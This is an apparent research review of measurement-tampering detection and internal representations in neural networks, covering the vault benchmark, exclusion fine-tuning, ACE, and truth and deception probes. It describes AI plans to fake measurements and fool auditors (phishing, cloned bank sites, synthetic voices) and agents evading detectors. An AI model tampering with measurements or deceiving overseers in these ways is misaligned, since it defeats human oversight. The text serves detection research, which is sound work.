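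According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers prevented it from using these directions, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities. A model trained only to forecast readings might make its forecasts without such directions. If someone then trained it to answer questions about the diamond, its answers might depend on a different internal state than its forecasts do.

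The results also depend on how the experimenter makes the change and on the context. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports that, in a model that answers questions about images, one method of replacing a country changed the capital from Ottawa to Canberra, while another left it at Ottawa. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention that made a model treat questions as factual when the prompt was otherwise empty, but had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras. A failed swap is therefore weak evidence against sharing, and evidence from a successful swap has the limits discussed earlier for interchange interventions.

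### The same features in three languages

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by splitting its activations into "features", components that often respond to one recognisable concept. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California during the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", despite the direct path mentioned earlier. This experiment also tests only one prediction, so it doesn't show whether several predictions share an intermediate result.

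"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested three predictions by asking a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" from an English prompt made the model give a synonym in the right language each time. Replacing the features for size with English features for temperature made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language.

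The synonym swap required six times the features' normal strength, which is a reason for caution. It began to work at about four times normal strength in all three languages, as one would expect if they share a mechanism. Of the 27 multilingual features the researchers identified, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The three answers are also translations of one another, so they show sharing between languages, which is a weaker result than sharing between different questions.

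The same model reuses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is active both in ordinary sums and when the model predicts the year of a journal article from its volume number, much as the Llama neurons described earlier handle both numbers and months. Replacing it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed one predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they mostly present the successes. Their examples show that a large language model sometimes shares intermediate results across predictions, but not how often.

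### A shared board and many local rules

The best-known example of a shared internal state is in OthelloGPT, a small network that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and one move can flip discs in several directions. According to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), the network has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares it to a crow that listens to games through a window, starts to call out legal moves, and is found to have laid out seeds in the exact pattern of the current game.

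*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early findings. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, while small neural networks got as few as 1.7% wrong. A year later, Neel Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes were more than 99% accurate from the end of the fourth layer. Changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the moves OthelloGPT predicted.

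This is good evidence of sharing, because one disc can determine whether several moves are legal. The network seems to update its representation of the board first and then use it to predict moves on up to 60 squares.

Later work looked at how the model works out moves from the board. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found neurons that follow simple local rules, such as recognising one diagonal pattern that makes a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search and found that decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions about the game describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well.

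The researchers also tested whether these neurons affect the network's predictions. A move to square H3, for example, may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or because of discs in another line. They switched off the neurons for one such pattern, then compared positions where only that pattern made the move legal with positions where only another pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first group and 0.76% of the second. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most positions the probability did not fall that far, so the network must have other ways to predict the move.

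OthelloGPT therefore uses a shared representation of the board to predict moves, but seems to have no single step that decides whether a move is legal. It has many small rules that each cover some cases. Similarly, if a vault predictor's three forecasts shared only a record of the vault's contents, intervening on that record could change all three, even though no state in the network would represent "the diamond is there".

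### Objects in boxes

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tests a case closer to the vault. Each prompt describes several boxes and their contents, then lists operations that add, remove or move objects, and CodeLlama-13B predicts what one box contains. The model's activations include tags such as "exist" and "remove", which the researchers changed in the third layer.

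Changing the "remove" tag at the word for the object worked about equally well wherever the operation came in the text, but changing it at the name of the box had no effect. This suggests that the model records a removal with the object, not in a single list for each box. In tests without moves, changing the "exist" tag always had the intended effect on the target object but often disturbed the other objects in the answer.

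The experiment shows that the model uses the tags to predict the contents of a box, but it doesn't test whether the same tag would also control an answer about the shiniest object or the number of objects left.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

The evidence against sharing so far has been that some tasks don't use a particular state. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe an accurate predictor that may lack the expected state altogether. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its forecasts had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

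The simulations used Newton's law, in which the force between the sun and a planet depends on their masses and the distance between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output this force, then searched for a formula that matched its outputs. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

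Force may be an unfair test, because it depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects the orbit the model was trained to predict. But the researchers also trained the model on 100 simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, and again it generalised poorly. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The tests involved further training on a few new examples and no internal interventions, so they show what the model learns easily and only indirectly how it forecasts orbits. The model could contain a usable state that further training fails to use. Still, an accurate forecast does not require the intermediate quantity that a physicist would use. Kepler predicted orbits from their shapes without a theory of force, and a network could do something similar.

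Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample of these labels, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, no better than one that had not. Networks trained to output the whole board often got it wrong, but their incorrect boards frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The researchers concluded that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves.

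That tendency would be a serious problem in the vault, because a predictor that groups programs by their readings would treat real and fake positives alike.

### Changing one fact and checking the rest

Another way to test sharing is to edit a fact a language model has learned and see whether related answers change. If Lionel Messi joins a new team, for example, the league he plays in may change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). They wrote about 19 to 27 test questions per edit, including some whose answers should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked and questions the model had answered correctly beforehand.

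Methods that edit the weights had average accuracies between 38% and 66%. These averages overstate how well the methods work, since some questions require no change. On questions that use the new fact as a first step, GPT-2 scored between 17% and 38%, depending on the method. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked much better overall. For LLaMA, it beat one of the leading editing methods by 29 percentage points.

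These failures could mean that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each kind of question, or that it has a shared state that the edit misses. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used an intervention to separate the two explanations. Shi trained three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on new facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could then state the new fact 97–100% of the time, but they correctly answered only about 30% of questions that required a second step, such as naming the head of state of that person's country. Before the edits, they had answered 51–54% of the corresponding questions correctly.

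Shi then took the model's internal state for the new country from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted it into a middle layer at the point where the question refers to the person's country. This raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55% for Qwen2.5, 35–45% for Llama 3 and 45–51% for Qwen3. The unedited models scored 51%, 43% and 45%, respectively, with their original facts. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

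The second step therefore reads a state that represents the country, and ordinary training leaves that state largely unchanged. After training, the state in Qwen2.5 was still closer to the old country than to the new one in 62% of questions. The experiment is also evidence against a single shared state, because the model could output "Japan" while the next step still used the old country. Shi changed this by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the internal state towards the model's normal representation of the new country. Accuracy on the original questions then rose to 62–71%.

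He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, studied where in the network an edited fact has to be for the model to use it in two-step questions. A transformer runs its layers in order, so a fact that becomes available in layer 20 comes too late for a step in layer 10. The researchers edited GPT-J-6B in one layer or in several and measured its accuracy on these questions.

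| Layers edited | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% |

Writing the fact into six layers nearly doubled the average, but I think the extra copies mostly made the model more likely to output the new word, rather than helping it use the fact at different depths. The whole improvement came from questions where the edited fact is the second step, and the answer to those is the word that the edit trained the model to output. When the model had to use the new fact to find something else, six copies did slightly worse than one. The edits also spread to neighbouring facts, and the score for leaving those unchanged fell from 76.3 to 17.0.

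*Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) reports the same loophole in a version of the benchmark that He and colleagues used. In 1,852 cases, the edited word was the final answer. High scores on such questions are weak evidence that a model's other answers depend on the edited fact.

### Task variety, capacity and reuse

A network should be more likely to share intermediate results if it has to do many different tasks, has limited capacity, and needs the same result for many outputs. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) varied the number of tasks. Small transformers learned to solve geometry problems about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. They received a code number for each city but not its coordinates.

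Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity levelled off at about 0.85 in the later layers that Park compared. The activations of a network trained on all seven tasks looked like a world map when plotted along their main directions of variation.

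This supports the idea that task variety favours a common representation. But similarity between two networks doesn't show that the tasks within one network use the same state, and Park didn't test that by intervention. A better hint is that a network couldn't learn the crossing-lines problem alone, but could when it also learned any of the other tasks. Park suggests that the other task provided coordinates the harder one could use.

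Adding a task also adds an output that needs the coordinates, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of task variety from that of repeated use. There is less evidence on capacity. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if limited capacity led models to share more. The two models may differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean test of capacity.

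Park also tested whether the seven-task network could add new places to its map. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and trained the network on them using one task at a time. After learning the cities through angles, the network could use them to a significant extent in all the other tasks, but after learning them through distances, it could use them only for distances. Adding distance problems to another task's training made the results worse than training on the better of the two tasks alone. A probe that could locate ordinary cities made errors nearly ten times larger on Atlantis when the training had included distances.

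A vault predictor could fail in the same way. If it has a shared state for the diamond and later learns about a new kind of robbery mainly from shine readings, it might learn to forecast the shine correctly without connecting the robbery to the shared state. When a network had the invented cities in its training data from the start, the probe located them as accurately as any other cities, so the location of Atlantis did not cause Park's result.

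## Do tampering detectors that assume sharing work?

If a predictor derives all its forecasts from one shared fact, a detector that exploits this should be able to tell real positives from fake ones. Roger and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2023, comparing seven detectors on four datasets. They designed only one of the seven, exclusion fine-tuning, around a shared fact, as a first practical attempt at what their imaginary robot Rob does by deduction.

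### Four datasets

In slightly simplified code, these are the vault programs with the shiny glass and with the rock:

| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `vault = [Diamond()]` | `vault = [Diamond()]` |
| Protector | `vault.append(ShinyGlass())` | `max_shine = lambda _: 5`; `vault.insert(0, HardRock())`; `str = lambda _: "[Diamond()]"` |
| Robber | `stolen = vault.pop()` | `stolen = vault.pop()` |
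| Shine, hardness and text | All good | All good |
| Diamond still there? | Yes | No |

Here, `append` adds an object to the end of the list, `insert(0, …)` adds one to the front, and `pop()` removes the last one. Each `lambda` line replaces a function with one that always returns the same answer. Most programs in the dataset are messier. Some put an action inside a condition or turn it into a comment, which never runs, and some write the number 4 as (4 + 2) − (1 + 1). The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each without a random quarter of the hard templates.

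In the generated stories, an AI has to earn a certain profit by a deadline, and each story ends once the AI has explained its plan. GPT-4 wrote the stories and labelled whether an auditor would find the money on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records, and whether it would really be in the account. In one fake positive, the AI plans to copy the bank's website, lure the auditor there with a phishing email, and use synthetic voices to play invented customers. The trusted stories are in very simple English. The untrusted ones include deliberately confusing cases, in which an AI really earns the money by hacking, or outsiders try to make a success look like a failure.

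The text properties dataset is more contrived. Each input contains a text and a list of instructions for revising it, each of which applies only if the text meets some condition. The last instruction always asks for expressions of joy, confident predictions and a disguised film reference. The latent fact is whether the text meets that instruction's condition, such as having more than ten full stops. The measurements are whether the revised text shows positive emotions, makes predictions and refers to a film. Other instructions can produce a fake positive by asking for happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a mention of an action film.

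In the function correctness dataset, each input contains a programming problem, some test cases and a function meant to solve the problem. The latent fact is whether the function is correct, and each test result is a measurement. In a shortened example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first one, but still passes both of its tests, 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Trusted functions have at most four lines, and the researchers removed short functions that were wrong but passed some tests.

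For each dataset, they used the smallest language model that could predict the measurements reasonably well. The last column below gives that model's AUROC for predicting individual measurements on untrusted inputs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives | Model | Forecast AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 25,000 per version | 20% | 8% | CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 0.97 |
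| Generated stories | 3,825 | 11% | 13% | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.92 |
| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 2% | MPT, 7 billion | 0.84 |
| Function correctness | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77 |

The predictors for the last two datasets are weak, which makes detector failures there hard to interpret. A model that often gets the measurements wrong may not have computed the fact either.

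### Six detectors that do without a shared fact

Three of the detectors are simple. The first is a model trained only on trusted data to predict whether all the measurements are good. The second is the full predictor's own "all good" output, which helps only if the predictor is more confident when nothing strange is going on. The third is a new probe on the full predictor, trained on trusted labels without changing the predictor itself. This probe may detect the shared fact, or it may only detect whether all the measurements are good.

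The most successful detector looks for signs of failed tampering. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond and an AI hacks only one of them. The footage then conflicts, which shows that something is wrong. An honest plan that goes badly is more likely to lose the diamond and make both cameras show an empty vault. Roger and colleagues therefore treat mixed readings as evidence of tampering, and build the detector as follows:

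1. Label every trusted program "no tampering". There are 5,000 of these in the vault dataset.
2. Label every untrusted program with mixed readings "tampering". There are 3,000 of these.
3. Leave out all other programs, and train a probe on the predictor's activations to tell the two groups apart.
4. Use the probe on untrusted programs whose readings are all good.

The probe never trains on successful tampering, so it works only if successful tampering looks like failed tampering inside the predictor. This also assumes common structure, but in the tampering rather than the diamond. The researchers point out that some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. The method may also raise false alarms when the AI protects the cameras from someone else's tampering, because such a plan could easily have ended in mixed readings too.

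A different probe is meant to detect unfamiliarity. It is trained to distinguish trusted programs from untrusted ones, using only programs whose readings are all good. In the vault dataset, the untrusted group contains 8,000 real positives and 2,000 fake ones, all with the same training label. The hope is that the fake positives differ more from the trusted programs than the real ones do, so that the probe scores them as more likely to be untrusted.

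The remaining probe comes after an erasure. The researchers average the predictor's activations over untrusted programs with all-good readings, and again over those with at least one bad reading. The difference between the two averages is a direction d that carries the information "all good". They remove this direction from every list of activations z,

z′ = z − (z · d) d / |d|²,

and train a probe on the trusted labels using what is left. Since "all good" is no longer available to a linear probe, it may have to use the fact instead. The risk is that the erasure removes much of the fact as well. In the vault, the diamond is there in four out of five untrusted programs with all-good readings and almost never in the others, so the two directions could be similar.

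### How exclusion fine-tuning should work

Suppose a predictor works out whether the diamond is there (y) and looks separately for clues that someone has faked each reading (t₁, t₂ and t₃). It forecasts a good reading if the diamond is there or someone has faked that reading:

mᵢ = y OR tᵢ.

The predictor also has to forecast whether all three readings will be good. One way to compute this is

all good = y OR (t₁ AND t₂ AND t₃).

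In this computation graph, the fact leads directly to the "all good" output, and a separate path leads there from the tampering clues. Exclusion fine-tuning tries to keep the first path and lose the second. It trains the three separate forecasts on every program, but it does not train the "all good" output on untrusted programs whose readings are all good. (One passage in the paper has the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the appendix both leave out the all-good programs.)

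| Program | y | t₁, t₂, t₃ | Training label for "all good" | Output from y alone | Output from y and the clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, diamond safe | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trusted, diamond gone | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted, diamond gone, one reading faked | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrusted, real positive | 1 | Varies | None | 1 | 1 |
| Untrusted, fake positive | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | None | 0 | 1 |

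On every labeled example, y alone gives the right output. Fitting the labels therefore doesn't require the path from the clues, and training may never create it. The "all good" output would then depend on whether the diamond is there, and would be 0 for a fake positive.

The separate forecasts also matter, because untrusted programs contain new ways for the diamond to survive and the model has to learn about them to forecast the three readings. The detector relies on the model recording what it learns in the shared y, where the "all good" output can use it even though nobody trained that output on those programs.

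The method fails on a slightly different graph. A predictor could compute the three forecasts first and then combine them:

all good = m₁ AND m₂ AND m₃.

This is logically the same as the earlier formula, but the fact now affects the output only through the forecasts. Training keeps every part of the graph, because trusted programs require the final AND and the separate forecasts on untrusted programs require the links from the clues. The output is 1 for fake positives, so exclusion fine-tuning can fail even if the predictor computes the fact once and uses it for every measurement.

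### Results on the four datasets

On the vault, the probe for failed tampering had an AUROC of 0.93, the unfamiliarity probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. These three and the probe after erasure all beat the simple detectors. Roger and colleagues describe these results inconsistently. In their account of the results, they write that no detector came close to a probe trained on the true labels. But in a summary table they write that four detectors did, and in their discussion that the best methods almost matched that probe.

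Even a detector at 0.93 makes many mistakes. If the scores of real and fake positives follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that lets through only 5% of the fakes rejects about a third of the real positives.

The vault scores were about as high on programs with action templates that the training data had left out. They also changed little when the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and other common words, with random letters. The predictor still forecast the readings well on the scrambled code. The researchers took this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns that don't depend on prior knowledge of Python. A predictor that learns patterns in the templates may still track the diamond, but following the vault's contents step by step is less necessary.

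On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best, followed by the unfamiliarity probe and the probe after erasure. Exclusion fine-tuning did badly. Detectors trained on trusted labels scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fake positives above real ones. The researchers attribute this to some feature that separates the two but has the opposite meaning from what the trusted stories suggest.

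On text properties, the probes for failed tampering and unfamiliarity beat both guessing and the simple detectors but were far from the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest ones. In a post about the work, Roger and colleagues say that exclusion fine-tuning worked only on the vault dataset.

They thought the stories and text properties probably did have the right structure, with measurements that agree because of the latent fact. The failures there are evidence against exclusion fine-tuning as a practical method, but only weak evidence against sharing, because the predictors may compute no shared fact, or they may compute one and still work out "all good" from the three forecasts.

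### A score of 0.89, and 0.90 without the key step

The method scored 0.89 on the vault, but Roger and colleagues concluded that the shared fact it was built to exploit was unlikely to account for its performance. They tested this by removing the step that relies on sharing. They trained a model on all the data except the untrusted programs with all-good readings, so it could no longer learn from the separate forecasts about new ways for the diamond to survive. If sharing were responsible for the method's success, the score should have dropped, but it was 0.90.

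The training data suggests another explanation. In both versions of the training, every untrusted program with a label for "all good" is labeled "no", because at least one of its readings is bad. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever it sees the kind of code that occurs only in untrusted programs, such as code that replaces functions or plants decoys.

A similar rule would also score well on the test set. The researchers left out real positives in which at least one reading would have been good even without the diamond, although such programs made up half of the data they generated. A test program therefore never combines a safe diamond with tampering that would have worked. They left these programs out because a detector of tampering removes the incentive to tamper just as well as a detector of diamonds. But this means that a high score on the vault can't show whether any of the seven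 detectors is detecting tampering or the diamond.

The result shows only that the score is not evidence for or against a shared fact. The predictor may still compute one, because the labels in the shortened training also fit y and the model may have learned y from them. Roger and colleagues had conceded that no simple test could confirm the structure they were trying to build into their datasets, and their detectors did not provide such a test. Interchange interventions on the vault predictor would check for a shared fact more directly, because they could show whether one state changes all three forecasts, but the researchers report none.

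### Evidence of tampering or tampering itself

The labels for the failed-tampering probe fit "someone is tampering" and "the auditor will find evidence of tampering" equally well. Both statements are false for trusted inputs and true for inputs with mixed readings. They differ on fake positives, where the tampering succeeds and the auditor finds nothing.

Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories to expose this problem. They added a passage to each input that states whether the auditor's findings will conflict and whether there will be evidence of tampering. This passage gives the predictor an easy way to forecast the measurements, and the probe no longer works. The probe seems to learn whether the auditor will find evidence.

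Training a new model on the same labels worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some variants. The researchers presume that learning to forecast the measurements makes a predictor track what the auditor will find, which changes what a detector on top of it learns. If so, a predictor's training can make the wrong property easier to read than the right one. They admit that the added passage is unrealistic, but a capable predictor might infer on its own whether an overseer would notice.

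### Why correct functions may not need a shared fact

A predictor could forecast test results by checking only the lines of code that each test runs. For the function that returns twice the first number, the predictor only has to compute that twice 1 is 2 and twice 2 is 4, without determining whether the function adds correctly in general.

In vault programs without tampering, whether the diamond is present determines all three readings. A function's correctness doesn't always determine its test results, because a correct function passes every test but an incorrect one may pass any number of them. In 45% of the untrusted examples, the function passes some tests and fails others. A predictor that computed only whether the function is correct would still have to do most of its computation separately for each test when the function is wrong.

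This also undermines the probe for failed tampering. In the vault, mixed readings are a sign that something has interfered with the measurements, but an ordinary bug can produce mixed test results, so the probe learns to recognise partly wrong functions. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether a predictor for this dataset would have a common reason for its forecasts. They still considered the dataset the closest of the four to a problem that practitioners would soon face, even though it unrealistically shows the predictor the tests in advance. A shared fact may therefore be least likely in the setting that most resembles ordinary use.

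However, the poor results here are not strong evidence for separate computations, because the model may have been too weak for the task. The predictor forecast test results with an AUROC of only 0.77, and training on the true labels didn't produce a good detector either.

### Higher scores since 2023

Other researchers tried anomaly detectors on different tasks, as in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) returned to the vault and the stories in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They trained new predictors, using CodeGen-350M for the vault and Pythia-1B for the stories, and averaged each score over eight runs. The probe for failed tampering now scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories.

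They give the corresponding scores from 2023 as 0.95 and 0.86, although the earlier paper's text gives 0.93 for the vault. They suspect the improvement comes from small differences in how the predictors were initialised and in the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing the numbers directly. If random differences can matter this much, a gap of a few hundredths between two detectors in the 2023 results is weak evidence that one is better. If the scores for real positives and fakes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.985 that lets through 5% of the fakes rejects about 8% of the real positives.

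Their own method, ACE, starts from the fact that trusted labels fit more than one property. It trains two classifiers at once:

1. Both classifiers learn the trusted labels.
2. On untrusted inputs, without using any measurements, the method finds the cases where the first classifier leans most towards "no" and the second towards "yes".
3. It trains both to be more confident in their disagreement about those cases, and repeats the search as training goes on.

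The first classifier is supposed to track the fact, and the second its appearance. The two can still agree everywhere else. ACE came within 0.01 of the best probe on the vault. On the stories, it did worse than that probe but much better than the simple detectors.

ACE needs a lower limit for how often the two properties differ. Daniels and colleagues set it at 10% of untrusted inputs, which was about the true share of fake positives. They prove that the correct pair of classifiers is guaranteed to have the lowest possible loss only if the limit is no higher than the true rate. If tampering is rarer than the limit, training pushes the classifiers apart on honest inputs too. They suggest estimating the limit by raising it until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse, but they chose the cut-off using true labels. The classifiers may also disagree about some irrelevant feature. Untrusted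 inputs are harder than trusted ones throughout, so there are many such features.

These results make the benchmark look much more solvable than it did in 2023, but they add little evidence that the predictor computes a shared fact. The best detector looks for traces of tampering, and ACE does not rely on there being several measurements. Neither requires the predictor to derive its forecasts from a single state. Daniels and colleagues did not retest exclusion fine-tuning, the one method that does require this.

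### From fixed programs to agents

Both sets of experiments use fixed data. In the vault, the protector's tampering comes from templates, and in the stories, GPT-4 describes it on request. No AI learned to get good readings by tampering or to avoid a detector. Roger and colleagues named this as a limitation and called for tests with agents that have an incentive to evade detection.

Such agents would be a particular problem for the probe that works best. Training for good readings rewards successful tampering and penalises failed attempts, so an agent might produce many fake positives but very few mixed readings, leaving the probe little to learn from. The researchers suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, which is easier than fooling every measurement at once. They also suggest training a copy of the agent with a smaller penalty for inconsistent readings, in an environment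 where tampering does less harm. Either way, a probe trained on clumsy tampering that people arranged would have to detect skilled tampering that an agent discovered for itself.

ACE avoids this difficulty because it doesn't need failed attempts, and Daniels and colleagues suggest using it for agents that leave none. But it still needs a limit on how common fake positives are, and their frequency would change as the agent learned.

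## Does a representation found on trusted inputs keep its meaning on untrusted ones?

Several of the vault detectors learn to recognise something on trusted programs and then use what they learned on untrusted ones. Researchers have studied this step separately, mostly with language models that answer questions or judge statements. They fit a probe on one kind of input, apply it unchanged to another kind where they also know the answers, and measure how much its score drops.

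### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. The correct answer to Alice's prompts is also the answer the model is about to give, much as a safe diamond and good readings occur together on trusted programs. The two answers differ when the model makes its trained errors on Bob's prompts. The researchers trained linear probes for the correct answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

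They measured success as a share of the gap between the model's untruthful and truthful answers:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The best probes compared the activations for the same question followed by each possible answer, and recovered 89% of the AUROC gap. When they were also trained on easy questions and tested on harder ones, they recovered 75%, with an AUROC of about 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes worked best in the middle layers, while those on late layers tended to track the answer the model was about to output.

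This result was encouraging, but the setting was favourable. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports that newer models fine-tuned in the same way often learned to answer everything correctly before they learned Bob's errors. If a model works out the correct answer and then changes it in its later layers, the correct answer is still present in the middle layers in its usual form.

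### Three causes of a drop

A probe's score on new inputs can fall for three reasons:

1. The model no longer computes the fact.
2. The model computes the fact but stores it elsewhere, for example in another direction or another layer.
3. The probe had learned something else, which happened to match the fact on the inputs used for training.

A failing detector needs a different remedy in each case. No probe can help with the first. The second requires a way to find the new location without labels. Better trusted data might fix the third. Two tests help to tell the cases apart.

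| Test | Fact no longer computed | Fact stored elsewhere | Probe learned something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a new probe with true labels on the new inputs | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Hold the fact fixed, vary a suspected cue, and watch the old probe | No effect | No effect | Score changes |

Neither test is perfect. A new probe can succeed by learning a cue found only in the new inputs, and it can fail if the model stores the fact in a form that a linear probe can't read. For the quirky models, the first test gave a clear result. Probes trained on true labels did about as well in Bob's contexts as in Alice's (0.862 and 0.867), so the models still computed the fact.

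### One direction for truth, or several

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a general representation of truth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, one for each of five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction, and descriptions of right and wrong conduct. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on and transferred well to the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.

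The probes did equally badly on a set where the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so a true one is labeled a lie. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score close to 0 on these labels, so a low score is partly due to how the lies are defined. A score near 0.5 means the probes consistently tracked neither the truth nor the user's expectation.

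A probe trained on all the sets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that training on one domain fails to find them. They also found narrow directions. After removing the general ones from the activations, they could still train probes that worked on one kind of statement and performed close to chance on the rest.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. Their probes predicted whether a model's own answer was right on seven question sets, from trivia to school mathematics. Probes for Qwen 2.5 7B transferred between similar sets, such as two collections of general-knowledge questions, but mostly failed to transfer between less similar ones. A probe trained on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the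 seventh itself.

Part of the disagreement concerns how to compare two probes. Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs pointed in very different directions, but Ying and colleagues showed that the ordinary angle between probes predicts transfer only moderately well (R² = 0.56). Activations hardly vary in most directions, so differences there have little effect on a probe's scores. When Ying and colleagues weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it, the angle predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). The two papers also study different properties, and a model may represent that a sentence is false without representing that its own wrong answer is wrong.

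Other results support a general direction. According to *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on a broad set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions. Training on the new inputs therefore does not always produce the best probe. *Rift* (2026) reports that deception probes transfer between languages, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the lying ones. Transfer between model families was more fragile under the same control.

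### What a joint probe can hide

A single probe that works everywhere is weaker evidence for a shared state than it seems. Let y be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose two activations, u and v, behave as follows:

| | u | v | u + v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted inputs | y | 0 | y | y |
| Untrusted inputs | 0 | y | y | −y |

A probe trained on trusted inputs could read u alone, which is useless on untrusted ones. A joint probe can read u + v, which is always right. We could say that the model moves the fact from u to v on untrusted inputs. We could equally say that the fact stays in u + v, and that the trusted probe mixed it with a cue, u − v, which agrees with the fact on trusted inputs and contradicts it on untrusted ones. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, and they are related by the same kind of rotation that made two copies of AND look like one.

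Fitting probes to these two kinds of input may therefore not be enough to distinguish the second cause from the third. To tell them apart, a researcher has to show that u − v responds to something identifiable, such as flattery or negation, while the truth stays the same. Interventions also help, since they can show whether later layers respond to u, v or both on a given input.

In the experiments by Azizian and colleagues, a probe trained on all seven sets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, as one would expect if the joint probe merely combined them. Ying and colleagues intervened on a smaller Llama model as it answered 1,024 factual questions. Adding a domain-specific direction raised the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05 on average, measured as a difference in log-probability. Adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects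 are small, and factual questions give an advantage to directions found on facts. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, which would make it good for monitoring even though the model doesn't use it. A probe for the vault would then work on all the inputs someone has tried, but there would be no common state to make it work on a new kind of input.

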